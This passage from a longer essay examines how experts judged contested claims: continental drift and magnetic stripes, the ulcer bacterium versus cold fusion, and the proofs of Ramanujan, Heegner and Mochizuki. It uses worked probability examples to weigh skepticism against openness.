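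In 1912 Wegener had said it was too early to look for causes, but his book proposed two. The tides raised by the Sun and Moon would drag continents westward, and a "pole-flight force", caused by the spinning Earth's bulge at the equator, would push them toward the equator. Harold Jeffreys, a leading geophysicist at Cambridge, calculated that both were far too weak. The British geologist Arthur Holmes supported drift but accepted these calculations. He wrote in *Radioactivity and Earth movements* that the tidal force would need to be ten billion times stronger to move continents, and would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. The pole-flight force is at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimeter, or half a percent of ordinary air pressure.

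Jeffreys also objected that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plow through. Wegener had relied on a report that continental rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300 degrees higher than the rock below it, so the continents could be solid while the rock beneath them was fluid. By 1929 it was clear that most continental rocks melt at lower temperatures. Jeffreys added that if the ocean floor were a fluid, its mountains would have flattened out long ago.

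He was right about this too. Continents do not plow through the ocean floor, because the floor moves along with them. Wegener had come close to this idea in 1912, when he suggested that the Atlantic floor keeps tearing open along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge and that hot material rises to fill the gap, but he later abandoned the suggestion.

### The reception in America and elsewhere

An anonymous reviewer in *Nature* wrote in 1922 that the theory, if substantiated, might change geology as Copernicus had changed astronomy. Leading geologists in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Britain and South Africa supported it. The reception in the United States was much worse, and historians often trace this to a symposium that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in 1926. The organizer, Willem van der Gracht, was a Dutch geologist who worked for an American oil company and favored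 drift.

Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, reprints the symposium's abstracts, which are less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Bailey Willis of Stanford wanted to reject the theory outright, partly because tearing a continent apart should have ruined the matching coastlines. Charles Schuchert of Yale calculated that if Newfoundland touched Ireland and Brazil touched Africa, a 1,200-mile gap would open between Central and South America. He also found that the two sides of the Atlantic shared no more than 5 percent of their fossil species, when he would have expected 50 to 75 percent. Yet he conceded that continents appear to have moved horizontally, by unknown amounts. Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins found Wegener's reasoning not wholly convincing but thought the theory quite probable. Van der Gracht concluded that most of the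 critics opposed Wegener's version and had no fundamental objection to continental movement.

Krill thinks the published volume nevertheless settled the matter for most North American geologists. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this. It points out that Americans had discussed drift extensively before 1926, and argues that the symposium papers were not strong enough to justify rejecting every form of the theory.

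The usual explanation for the rejection is that Wegener had no workable mechanism. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, asks why Europeans were then so much more receptive. Her answer, as summarized in Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, is that accepting the theory would have required American geologists to give up their deepest beliefs and methods. One such method was the "multiple working hypotheses" of the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, who taught that a scientist should weigh several explanations at once. Wegener stated his conclusion in the first chapter and then argued for it, which looked to some Americans like advocacy.

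O'Hara thinks there is a simpler explanation. Most of the evidence was in the Southern Hemisphere, and Europeans knew those rocks better than Americans did. This may explain why Americans were harder to convince, but not why some of them called the theory unscientific.

The mechanism cannot have been the whole problem, because Holmes offered a better one by the end of the 1920s. He proposed that rock heated by radioactive elements rises beneath the continents, spreads sideways and carries them along. The modern view is similar. Jeffreys complained that such models did not specify how the rock would flow, so nobody could evaluate them. That criticism was fair, but much weaker than showing that a force is ten billion times too small.

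Geologists were also dissatisfied with their existing theories. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes Daly's complaint in 1921 about the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". She takes this as evidence that the field was ready for a new theory. Anthony Hallam, a British geologist who also wrote on the history of his field, held the opposite view. Pellegrini (2019) quotes his view that discoveries made before their time almost always meet neglect or overwhelming opposition. Drift was not premature in Stent's strict sense, since geologists could connect it to much of what they knew, but they could not reconcile it with the physics they were offered.

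### Magnetic stripes on the ocean floor

The evidence that changed most minds came from magnetism. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field and keep that direction, so an old rock shows where the magnetic poles were when it formed. In 1957 Philip Dubois compared the pole positions calculated from European rocks with those from North American rocks. The difference was about what the opening of the Atlantic would produce. Many scientists were skeptical, partly because some rocks do not keep their magnetism well. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had found that banging his samples on a table could change their magnetic direction by up to 90 degrees.

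In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a magnetic map of the floor of the northeastern Pacific, made by towing an instrument behind a ship. It showed parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, some of them 1,000 kilometers long. Mason and Raff said that they could not explain the stripes.

The explanation combined two disputed ideas. Harry Hess and Robert Dietz had proposed that new ocean floor forms from hot rock at mid-ocean ridges, moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the Earth. Other researchers thought the Earth's magnetic field had reversed direction many times. If both ideas were right, new floor would be magnetized in the direction of the field at the time, and each reversal would start a stripe with the opposite magnetism. The stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other, and their widths should be proportional to the times between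 reversals, which geologists could measure independently by dating lava on land.

In 1965 Fred Vine of Cambridge and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson found the predicted symmetry in Mason and Raff's own map, around a ridge off Vancouver Island. The next year Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published profiles across a ridge in the far South Pacific. The stripes on the two sides mirrored each other, and they matched the known reversals of the last 3.4 million years if the floor had moved away from the ridge at 4.5 centimeters a year. At that speed, rock formed at the most recent reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should now be 35 kilometers from the ridge on each side. Neil Opdyke and others found the same sequence of reversals in sediment from the deep sea. Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks analyzed earthquake records from the South Pacific, which showed old ocean floor descending into the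 Earth.

By about 1968 most geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that carry continents and ocean floor together. They had not agreed on exactly what drives the plates, and researchers still debate it. Jeffreys never accepted plate tectonics, and in 1976, at 85, he still maintained that the Earth's interior was too strong for old ocean floor to sink into it.

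### The same idea in two papers

Morley worked out the explanation of the stripes before anyone had published it, and he sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963. Two neighboring stripes were together about 35 kilometers wide on average, and the field seemed to reverse about every half million years. The floor had therefore moved about 35 kilometers in a million years, or 3.5 centimeters a year. Morley warned that this figure was rough, but it was the right order of magnitude.

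*Nature* rejected the paper after two months, saying it had no room. Morley then sent it to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which kept it until late August and rejected it too. According to Morley's *The Zebra Pattern*, the referee called the idea interesting, "I suppose", but better suited to conversation over martinis than to the journal. Morley's earlier account, *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986), mentions a cocktail party rather than martinis, so the exact words are uncertain. Morley had meanwhile presented the idea to about 40 geologists and geophysicists at the Royal Society of Canada, and none of them asked a question.

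On September 7, 1963, *Nature* published a paper by Vine and his supervisor, Drummond Matthews, that gave essentially the same explanation. The journal had made opposite decisions about the same idea within a year, which is close to a natural experiment on its judgment.

The two cases are not a controlled comparison. Vine and Matthews had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean and computer calculations to go with it, while Morley was reinterpreting other people's data. They also worked at Cambridge, a center of research on the magnetism of rocks, and nobody can now separate the effect of their data from that of their affiliation. The reason for *Nature*'s initial rejection of Morley's paper is also in doubt. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading* says that both journals found his idea too speculative, but Morley reports that *Nature* mentioned only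 a lack of space. Vine told Morley in 1982 that his own paper, though published, had also met a generally poor reception at first.

Morley blamed referees with an interest in rejecting ideas from other people's laboratories, but a difference in background explains more. He had studied both geology and physics and read the literature of both, and he thought that probably nobody in his audience had read anything about sea-floor spreading or ancient magnetism. To someone without his background, the paper combined two doubtful ideas. A referee who gave each idea a one-in-three chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have given the combination one in nine. But together the ideas explained a striking pattern that nothing else explained, which was a reason to raise the probability of both.

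### Refuting the argument and refuting the conclusion

Jeffreys showed that two particular forces could not have moved the continents. This meant that Wegener's explanation was wrong, but some other force might still have moved them. One bad step in a mathematical proof can leave the conclusion with no support, whereas most of Wegener's evidence for drift did not depend on knowing its cause. The glacial deposits, for example, were still evidence for drift after Jeffreys ruled out tidal forces as the cause.

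Judging each piece of evidence separately can lead to the wrong conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a geologist in 1926 gives drift a 1 in 20 chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and that the coastlines, rocks, fossils and glacial deposits are each five times as likely if the continents moved as if they did not. Any one of these alone raises the probability to only about 21 percent, so a geologist who considers them one at a time will find none of them convincing. If they are independent, all four together multiply the odds by 5⁴, or 625, and raise the probability to 97 percent. Without the coastlines, the probability is still 87 percent.

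The four may not be independent, since a land bridge would account for many of the fossils and could have joined some of the rocks. The missing force also counts against drift, and the verdict depends heavily on how much weight it gets. If a geologist thinks the lack of any plausible force is 1,000 times as likely if continents stand still as if they drift, the 97 percent falls to about 3 percent. Jeffreys's admirers reasoned roughly like this. Van der Gracht argued that the missing mechanism deserved much less weight. When he was a student, leading geologists had said that huge sheets of rock could not have slid over one another in the Alps. Fieldwork then proved that they had, even though the mechanism was still almost as puzzling in 1926 as it had been before.

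A judge who gives the parts of an argument to separate helpers, as in iterated amplification, could thus receive a correct report on every part and still reach the wrong verdict on the whole. Mistakes in one part can also distort tests of another. Between 1925 and 1933 an international program of longitude measurements found no significant movement, because the instruments could detect only movement about as fast as Wegener's exaggerated rate. In 1943 the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson used the distribution of fossil mammals as evidence against drift. His test assumed Wegener's dates, but du Toit replied that the Atlantic had opened long before those mammals lived. Both tests were evidence against Wegener's version of drift but gave very little evidence on whether continents move.

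A good defense of the critics is that they were right to withhold belief, given the argument they had. Wegener got the dates wrong, proposed impossible forces and relied on measurements that could not show what he hoped. Anyone who accepted the whole book in 1924 would have accepted these errors too. The decisive observations needed instruments that did not yet exist, including a magnetometer that the US Navy later used to hunt submarines. A field that believed every bold theory with some good evidence would believe many false ones.

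This justifies suspending judgment, but many critics went further. Willis was still calling continental drift a fairy tale in 1944. Some critics also held Wegener to a stricter standard than they applied to the alternative, sunken land bridges. These were physically impossible too, but in 1932 Willis and Schuchert defended a version with narrower bridges. Jeffreys was more consistent, since he rejected land bridges for the same reason Wegener did.

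The defense also depends on how much evidence geologists could have gathered at the time. In a 2025 lecture that Milsom describes on his blog, Oreskes argued that the major pieces of plate tectonics were in place by the 1930s, and that military secrecy held the theory back. If she is right, geologists could have settled the question much sooner. They could have looked for better evidence without believing Wegener. The Carnegie Institution paid for du Toit's trip while most American geologists doubted the theory, and van der Gracht asked the 1926 symposium only to treat drift as a serious possibility. But after the mid-1920s, few people pursued the theory nearly as persistently as Wegener did.

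## Ulcer bacteria and cold fusion: how repeated experiments separated a true claim from a false one

Two disputed claims of the 1980s were easier to test than continental drift. Other laboratories already had most of the equipment, whereas geologists had waited half a century for the instruments they needed. In 1983 two doctors in Perth, Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, described an unknown bacterium in inflamed stomachs, and they came to believe it caused ulcers. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar of water at room temperature. Many specialists doubted both claims. The bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. Nobody has found a reliable way to reproduce cold fusion.

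### Why doctors doubted the bacterium

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Doctors blamed acid, and *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gives their maxim as "no acid — no ulcer". They had good evidence, since drugs that suppress acid heal most ulcers. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, and the acid theory did not explain why.

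Many doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no spiral bacteria. He attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Now I Know's *Gutting One Out* says his study shaped medical opinion for decades. But Palmer used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Warren's Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005), adds that well-preserved samples of stomach lining were rare before 1970. Warren, a pathologist, had better samples when he noticed the bacteria in 1979, and a silver stain made them easy to see.

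### The rejected abstract, the *Lancet* paper and the self-experiment

Marshall, then a trainee, joined Warren in 1981, and they studied 100 patients who had come for a stomach examination. Early in 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia refused their abstract for its annual meeting. *Adventures with spiral bugs and Helicobacter* (Lee, 2021) reproduces the refusal, a polite form letter about the number of submissions. The society had accepted 56 of the 67 abstracts it received, so its reviewers had ranked this one among the weakest 11. *Disbelief Greeted Classics In Top U.K. Medical Journals* (Dixon) lists other medical work with a similar start.

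*The Lancet* published two short letters from Warren and Marshall in June 1983 and their full study a year later. They had found the bacteria in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and in about 80 percent of those with stomach ulcers. But 58 of the 100 patients carried the bacteria, far more than had ulcers. Warren and Marshall wrote only that the bacteria might be an important factor in causing the disease. The bacteria might equally have settled in tissue that something else had damaged.

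Marshall tested this on himself in mid-1984. After an examination showed that his stomach was healthy, he drank a broth containing about a billion of the bacteria, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize*. Within days he was vomiting, and a tissue sample showed bacteria and inflammation. The bacteria could therefore infect and inflame a healthy stomach.

After Barry Marshall drank a broth containing the bacteria, he developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and recovered within weeks. Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* therefore has the wrong diagnosis in its title, and the experiment did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers. The Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist* says that he proved the cause of ulcers in 1984. But ten years later, an expert panel of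 the US National Institutes of Health still thought that causation was "more difficult to establish" for ulcers than for gastritis, partly because most infected people never get an ulcer.

### The treatment trials

If the bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, had treated ulcers with antibiotics from the late 1950s, and according to the blog Science-Based Medicine, he may have discovered the cause more than 25 years before Marshall and Warren. But he had no controlled trial, and many ulcers heal without treatment, so his patients' recoveries could not show that the antibiotics had helped.

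In a randomized trial published in 1988, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues gave 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers either cimetidine, which suppresses acid, or a bismuth compound for eight weeks. Some patients in each group also took an antibiotic for the first ten days, and the others took a placebo. Bismuth with the antibiotic eliminated the bacteria in 70 percent of patients, while cimetidine alone never did. Ulcers came back within a year in 84 percent of the patients who were still infected after treatment, compared with 21 percent of those who were not.

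These last two figures compare patients by how treatment turned out, and not by which treatment they had drawn. The patients who lost their infection might have differed in other ways, and bismuth might protect the stomach by itself. Later trials made both explanations much less likely:

| Trial | Patients | Everyone received | Half also received | Duodenal ulcers that returned within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
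| David Graham and colleagues, Houston, 1992 | 109 | Ranitidine, which suppresses acid | Two antibiotics and bismuth | 95% without the extra drugs, 12% with them |
| Enno Hentschel and colleagues, Vienna, 1993 | 104 | Ranitidine | Two antibiotics (the others took a placebo) | 86% without the antibiotics, 8% with them |

The Vienna trial used no bismuth, so the antibiotics were the only planned difference between the groups. Ulcers returned in 42 of 49 patients on placebo and 4 of 50 on antibiotics.

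NIH's *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (February 1994) recommends antibiotics or similar drugs for every infected patient with an ulcer. The panel could not explain how a stomach infection causes a sore in the duodenum, but it did not need to know this to recommend the treatment. It declined to recommend treating infected people without ulcers, or treating anyone to prevent stomach cancer, because the trials had not tested either.

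### Did doctors dismiss the idea irrationally?

The physician Kimball Atwood argued in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that doctors accepted the theory about as fast as the evidence for it arrived, and the dates mostly support him. He called the popular story a myth. In that story, as Discover tells it, the medical elite were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Until the late 1980s, no good controlled evidence showed that eliminating the bacteria kept ulcers away. In 1990, two years after Marshall's trial, a working party at the World Congress of Gastroenterology recommended the treatment for patients whose duodenal ulcers were hard to manage. The American panel followed a year after the Vienna results.

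Acceptance was slower in some countries than in others, and a commentary on a Vanderbilt University site calls the United States "particularly slow". The evidence could probably have come sooner, but patients took acid-suppressing drugs for years, so the manufacturers had little reason to pay for trials of a two-week cure.

The society's decision to reject Marshall's abstract is harder to defend than the doctors' caution. He was asking only to describe his findings at a meeting, not for the society's members to change how they treated ulcers. If his claim had been false, the talk would have wasted a few minutes, whereas a treatment guideline based on it could have harmed patients.

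Ignaz Semmelweis, an obstetrician in Vienna, also found a large effect, but he worked before medicine had such trials. In the 1840s about 10 percent of mothers died in the clinic where doctors and students delivered babies, mostly of childbed fever, and between 3 and 4 percent died in the neighboring midwives' clinic. Semmelweis suspected that doctors carried material from corpses on their hands. In 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 little more than 1 percent of mothers died in each clinic. Many leading obstetricians remained unconvinced. The comparison was better than most at the time, since the clinics admitted women on alternate days. But doctors had no accepted method for judging whether chance could explain such a difference, and death rates from the fever often rose and fell unpredictably. They also did not expect other hospitals to repeat a result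 using a written protocol and a comparison group. Semmelweis made it harder to persuade them by not publishing a full account until 1861.

### Fusion in a jar

In nuclear fusion, two light nuclei join and release millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode, and they said the cell then produced more heat than any chemical process could explain. The university announced this in a press release on March 23, 1989, more than two weeks before their paper appeared.

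A US Department of Energy panel reviewed the evidence for cold fusion in 1989. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) explains that deuterium atoms are farther apart in palladium than in ordinary deuterium gas, which does not fuse measurably. The fusion rate would have to be at least 10⁴⁰ times higher than theory predicts to match the Utah claims.

A stronger objection was that Fleischmann and Pons reported a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat implied. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, about equally often, and release an average of 3.65 million electron volts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, and roughly half of them should release a neutron. Even if every reaction produced tritium, the tritium would hit other deuterium nuclei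 and release about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt.

The few neutrons they reported were not real either. They had inferred the neutrons from a peak in a gamma-ray measurement, but a group at MIT pointed out that the peak was narrower than that type of detector could produce. Another team later monitored cells in Pons's own laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above the natural background.

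### Why some laboratories found heat

The heat was harder to dismiss because several other groups reported it. Most used open cells, which let the deuterium and oxygen gas escape. The gas carries away chemical energy at a rate of 1.53 volts times the current, so experimenters subtracted this amount from the electrical input and called any heat above the remainder "excess".

This calculation assumes that none of the gas turns back into water inside the cell. Suppose a cell runs at 4 volts and 1 ampere, so that the input is 4 watts and 2.47 watts should appear as heat. If half the gas recombines, the cell gives off 3.24 watts, and the experimenter records an excess of about 0.77 watts, or 19 percent of the input, without any fusion. Most of the claimed excesses were smaller than the correction for escaping gas. Closed cells avoid this problem by recombining all the gas on purpose, and groups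 that used them almost never found excess heat.

Recombination probably did not explain every report. The panel also found calibration errors, and it could not explain occasional bursts of heat that seemed too large for either cause. Among published or submitted studies, 5 groups reported excess heat and 13 found none. A team at Texas A&M University announced a confirmation on April 11 and withdrew it by June. When groups with positive results sent cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect usually did not appear. The Utah paper listed no control experiments, such as running the same cell with ordinary water.

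The panel concluded in November 1989 that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive". It did not say that anyone had disproved cold fusion, because supporters admitted that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could explain away any failed experiment. It recommended against a special research program but was open to modest support for carefully designed experiments.

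In 2004, the Department of Energy asked 18 scientists to review the evidence for cold fusion again. According to its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), they split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, one reviewer was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Most reviewers also said the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work. By contrast, the benefit of treating ulcer patients had grown as doctors found better drug combinations.

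Google paid for another attempt, which began in 2015 and cost $10 million, according to ITER's *Cold fusion*. The researchers wanted to know whether scientists had abandoned the subject too early, but *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports no evidence of the effect. In 2025 some of the same researchers increased fusion in palladium by 15 percent by using electrochemistry to load it with deuterium. This does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because the researchers were also firing fast deuterium ions at the metal and, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), the process uses far more energy than it produces.

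### What a judge could have known in the first month

| | Ulcer bacterium, June 1983 | Cold fusion, April 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | A hospital pathologist and a trainee doctor | A Fellow of the Royal Society and a chemistry professor |
| What they had published | Descriptions of an unknown bacterium in inflamed stomachs | Heat measurements without ordinary-water controls |
| What it contradicted | A belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach | Half a century of nuclear physics |
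| Support from others | Very little | Some announced confirmations, one of them later withdrawn |
| A quick check | Stain new or stored tissue samples | Count neutrons |

A judge who relied on reputation and early confirmations would have preferred cold fusion. Expert opinion about what was possible would not have reliably separated the claims either, because it counted against both. The physicists' opinion deserved more weight because it rested on precise measurements of the fusion reaction, while the belief that the stomach was free of bacteria rested partly on poor samples and unsuitable stains.

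The most useful way to test each claim was to ask what else would have to be true. If fusion had produced the Utah heat, the laboratory should have been full of dangerous radiation. A physicist could work this out in an afternoon, and the paper's own figures showed that the radiation was not there. If Warren was right, other pathologists would see the bacteria when they looked properly, and they soon did. But no judge in 1983 could have known that the bacteria caused ulcers. The best verdict then was that the bacteria were probably real and their role was unknown. The best verdict on cold fusion was that the heat needed an explanation and that fusion was very unlikely to be the right one.

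### Why skepticism can be the right policy

Breakthroughs are much rarer than merely sound work, which makes false acceptance an even bigger problem. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 is a breakthrough, and a judge accepts 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Among 100,000 proposals, the judge accepts 80 of the 100 true ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 false ones. Only about 1.6 percent of the 5,075 accepted proposals are true.

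Becoming more open-minded hardly helps. If the judge accepted all 100 true proposals and the same proportion of false ones, the share of accepted proposals that are true would rise to only 2 percent. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 44 percent, because the judge would accept only about 100 false proposals alongside the 80 true ones. Even if the stricter standard made the judge miss half of those 80, about 29 percent of accepted proposals would be true, still far more than 1.6 percent.

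Dixon found that four of the six most-cited papers in *The Lancet* and the *British Medical Journal* between 1955 and 1988 reported ideas that experts had at first rejected or disbelieved. This is limited evidence against such a strict standard, because he started from successes and did not measure how often rejected ideas turn out to be right. In the first example above, only 20 of the 94,925 proposals the judge rejects are true, or about 1 in 4,700.

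How skeptical a judge should be depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A 1.6 percent chance of a breakthrough may justify paying for a cheap test, but a 44 percent chance is too low to justify changing how doctors treat millions of patients. Skepticism does the most harm when a rejection is final, because nobody then collects the evidence that could reverse it.

Repeated tests can lead a skeptic to accept a true claim. Suppose each test gives a positive result for 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, so each positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. If a claim starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, one positive result raises the probability to 1.6 percent, two raise it to 20 percent, and three raise it to 80 percent. However, only about half of true claims would pass all three tests.

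The calculation also assumes that the tests do not share a source of error. At least four of the five groups that published or submitted reports of excess heat used open cells and could all have made the same mistake about escaping gas, so the five reports were much weaker evidence than five independent results would have been. The Houston and Vienna teams treated different patients with different drug combinations, and a shared mistake could not easily have produced such large differences in both trials.

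## Ramanujan, Heegner and Mochizuki: judging mathematics from outside the author's way of thinking

Mathematics ought to be easier to judge than medicine or geology, because a trained reader can check each step of a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial. But the judge needs a proof and must be able to follow it. Srinivasa Ramanujan sent formulas with almost no proofs, Kurt Heegner published a proof that few people read closely, and Shinichi Mochizuki published one that most experts could not follow.

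### How Hardy sorted Ramanujan's formulas

In January 1913 Ramanujan, a 25-year-old clerk in Madras, sent several pages of formulas to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. He had reportedly already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, Henry Baker and Ernest Hobson, and neither had helped him. Hardy went through the letter with his collaborator J. E. Littlewood, and they soon agreed that Ramanujan was a mathematician of the first rank.

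Hardy explained his reasoning in a lecture in 1936. He first looked for anything he recognized, and found that one formula was a classical result of Laplace's. Next came some integrals, which were his own specialty. He thought he could prove these, and did, with a good deal more trouble than he had expected. A third group "defeated me completely". It included this formula:

1/(1 + *e*^(−2π)/(1 + *e*^(−4π)/(1 + *e*^(−6π)/(1 + …)))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) · *e*^(2π/5)

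The left side is a continued fraction, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. Both sides come to 0.998136, which anyone with a table of logarithms could have confirmed in 1913. This would have been good evidence that Ramanujan had not made the formula up, though not a proof, since different numbers can agree to six decimal places. G. N. Watson published a proof in 1929.

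Hardy used a different argument. He thought Ramanujan's strangest formulas had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them, and because great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. He was judging the author, which worked because convincing false formulas were hard to produce. The argument would be much weaker for a machine that could produce thousands of them.

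Some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false. He said the error in his formula for the number of primes below *x* would usually be zero or small, however large *x* became. In fact, the error eventually exceeds any limit. Hardy later explained that Ramanujan's theory of primes would have been right if the zeta function, which governs how primes are distributed, had no complex zeros. The formula works well for numbers small enough to check by hand, so a numerical check would have supported this false claim as well as the true formula above. Ramanujan's record would also have supported both, since most of his other formulas were right.

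Hardy replied in February 1913 asking for proofs, because the value of the results that seemed new and important depended on how rigorous Ramanujan's methods were. Ramanujan was reluctant to explain them. He wrote back that he had told a professor in London that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12 under his theory, and that Hardy, on hearing the same, would direct him to the lunatic asylum. The equation has a precise meaning in the theory of the zeta function, but Ramanujan could not state that meaning in terms his readers accepted. A judge would have thought less of him from his explanations than from his results.

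### Heegner and the class number one problem

A whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this isn't true in some larger number systems. In the system that includes √−5, for example, the number 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and it equals one when factorization is unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured, in effect, that among the systems built from √−*d*, factorization is unique for exactly nine values of *d*: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. By 1934 mathematicians had proved that there could be at most one more value.

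Heegner, a German schoolteacher and radio engineer, published a proof in 1952 that there was no tenth value. He used modular functions, which have an unusual amount of symmetry. In a modern version of the argument, if *d* leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8 and the class number is one, a particular value of a modular function satisfies a cubic equation with whole-number coefficients. Comparing coefficients then gives a whole-number solution of

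*y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1)

This equation has only six such solutions: (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, ±2) and (2, ±6). They correspond to 3, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163, and simpler arguments deal with 1, 2 and 7.

The supposed gap was in the step that produces the cubic equation. Heegner took facts about these special values from Heinrich Weber's algebra textbook, and Weber had not proved everything he stated there. Mathematicians came to believe Heegner's proof depended on one of the unproved statements, but few of them read the proof closely. The reviewers for the two main abstracting journals made little effort to follow the argument, and a Princeton seminar in 1957–58 mentioned the paper without going into detail. Heegner also wrote obscurely and had no university post.

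In 1966, the year after Heegner died, Harold Stark and Alan Baker each solved the problem. The encyclopedia article *Stark–Heegner theorem* notes that Stark's proof had much in common with Heegner's, though Stark considers them different. Stark then went back to Heegner's paper and showed in 1969 that the gap was easy to close with long-established mathematics. Max Deuring and Bryan Birch also concluded that Heegner's proof was essentially correct.

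Mathematicians widely expected Gauss's conjecture to be true, so their doubts about Heegner's paper concerned the validity of his proof. Asking for a proof of the doubtful step was reasonable, but they wrongly treated an unanswered question as a defect and left it for more than a decade, when an expert could have answered it. Stark had a reason to answer it because he had just solved the problem himself, so he was not a weaker overseer of Heegner's work. Neglecting the paper did other harm too, because it contained new results on which whole numbers can be the area of a right triangle with rational sides, and a way of constructing points on curves that became an important tool in number theory decades later.

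### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is 30, slightly less than *c*. The conjecture is that *c* rarely exceeds *r* by much. More exactly, for any exponent larger than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have *c* greater than *r* raised to that exponent.

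In 2012 Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted a claimed proof on his website that used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely alone. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), on the science news site phys.org, reports that the proof is 600 pages long and that workshops in 2015 and 2016 failed to make it understood. Because of his reputation, many mathematicians at first assumed that the proof was sound and that they only needed to catch up.

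Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, sketches the central idea. He takes two copies of a number system and links them by raising numbers to the *N*th power. This respects multiplication but not addition: (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² does not equal 2² + 3². The link also multiplies by *N* a quantity called the height, which measures roughly how many digits a number has. Mochizuki claims that he can nevertheless reconstruct enough of each system from what the two share to compare heights on a single scale, with only a small error. If *h* is the height and *E* the error, this gives

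*Nh* ≤ *h* + *E*, and therefore *h* ≤ *E*/(*N* − 1)

A limit on heights of this kind would lead to the abc conjecture. Mochizuki derives the crucial comparison, Corollary 3.12 of his third paper, from Theorem 3.11.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that the comparison fails. They treated the copies of the same object as one object and traced how the argument matches the copies' scales of measurement. The matches were inconsistent, and correcting them weakened the inequality so much that it became useless. In the simplified version above, this is like finding that *E* is at least (*N* − 1)*h*, so that the inequality only amounts to *Nh* ≤ *Nh*, which is true of any height. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* (2025) quotes them describing the gap as serious and unfixable.

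Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had equated objects that the theory must keep apart, and so had refuted their own simplification of it. James Douglas Boyd, who later interviewed Mochizuki at length, eventually sided with Scholze and Stix. In a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), a post on Peter Woit's physics and mathematics blog, Boyd compares keeping the objects apart under separate labels to running the two halves of a faulty line of code on different computers, so that neither reports an error.

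The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. Acceptance changed few minds outside his circle. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Kirti Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that the objection to it is also wrong, and that Joshi's own work supplies what is missing. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and Woit reports that the experts he has asked are pessimistic about it.

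### Attempts to formalize the disputed step

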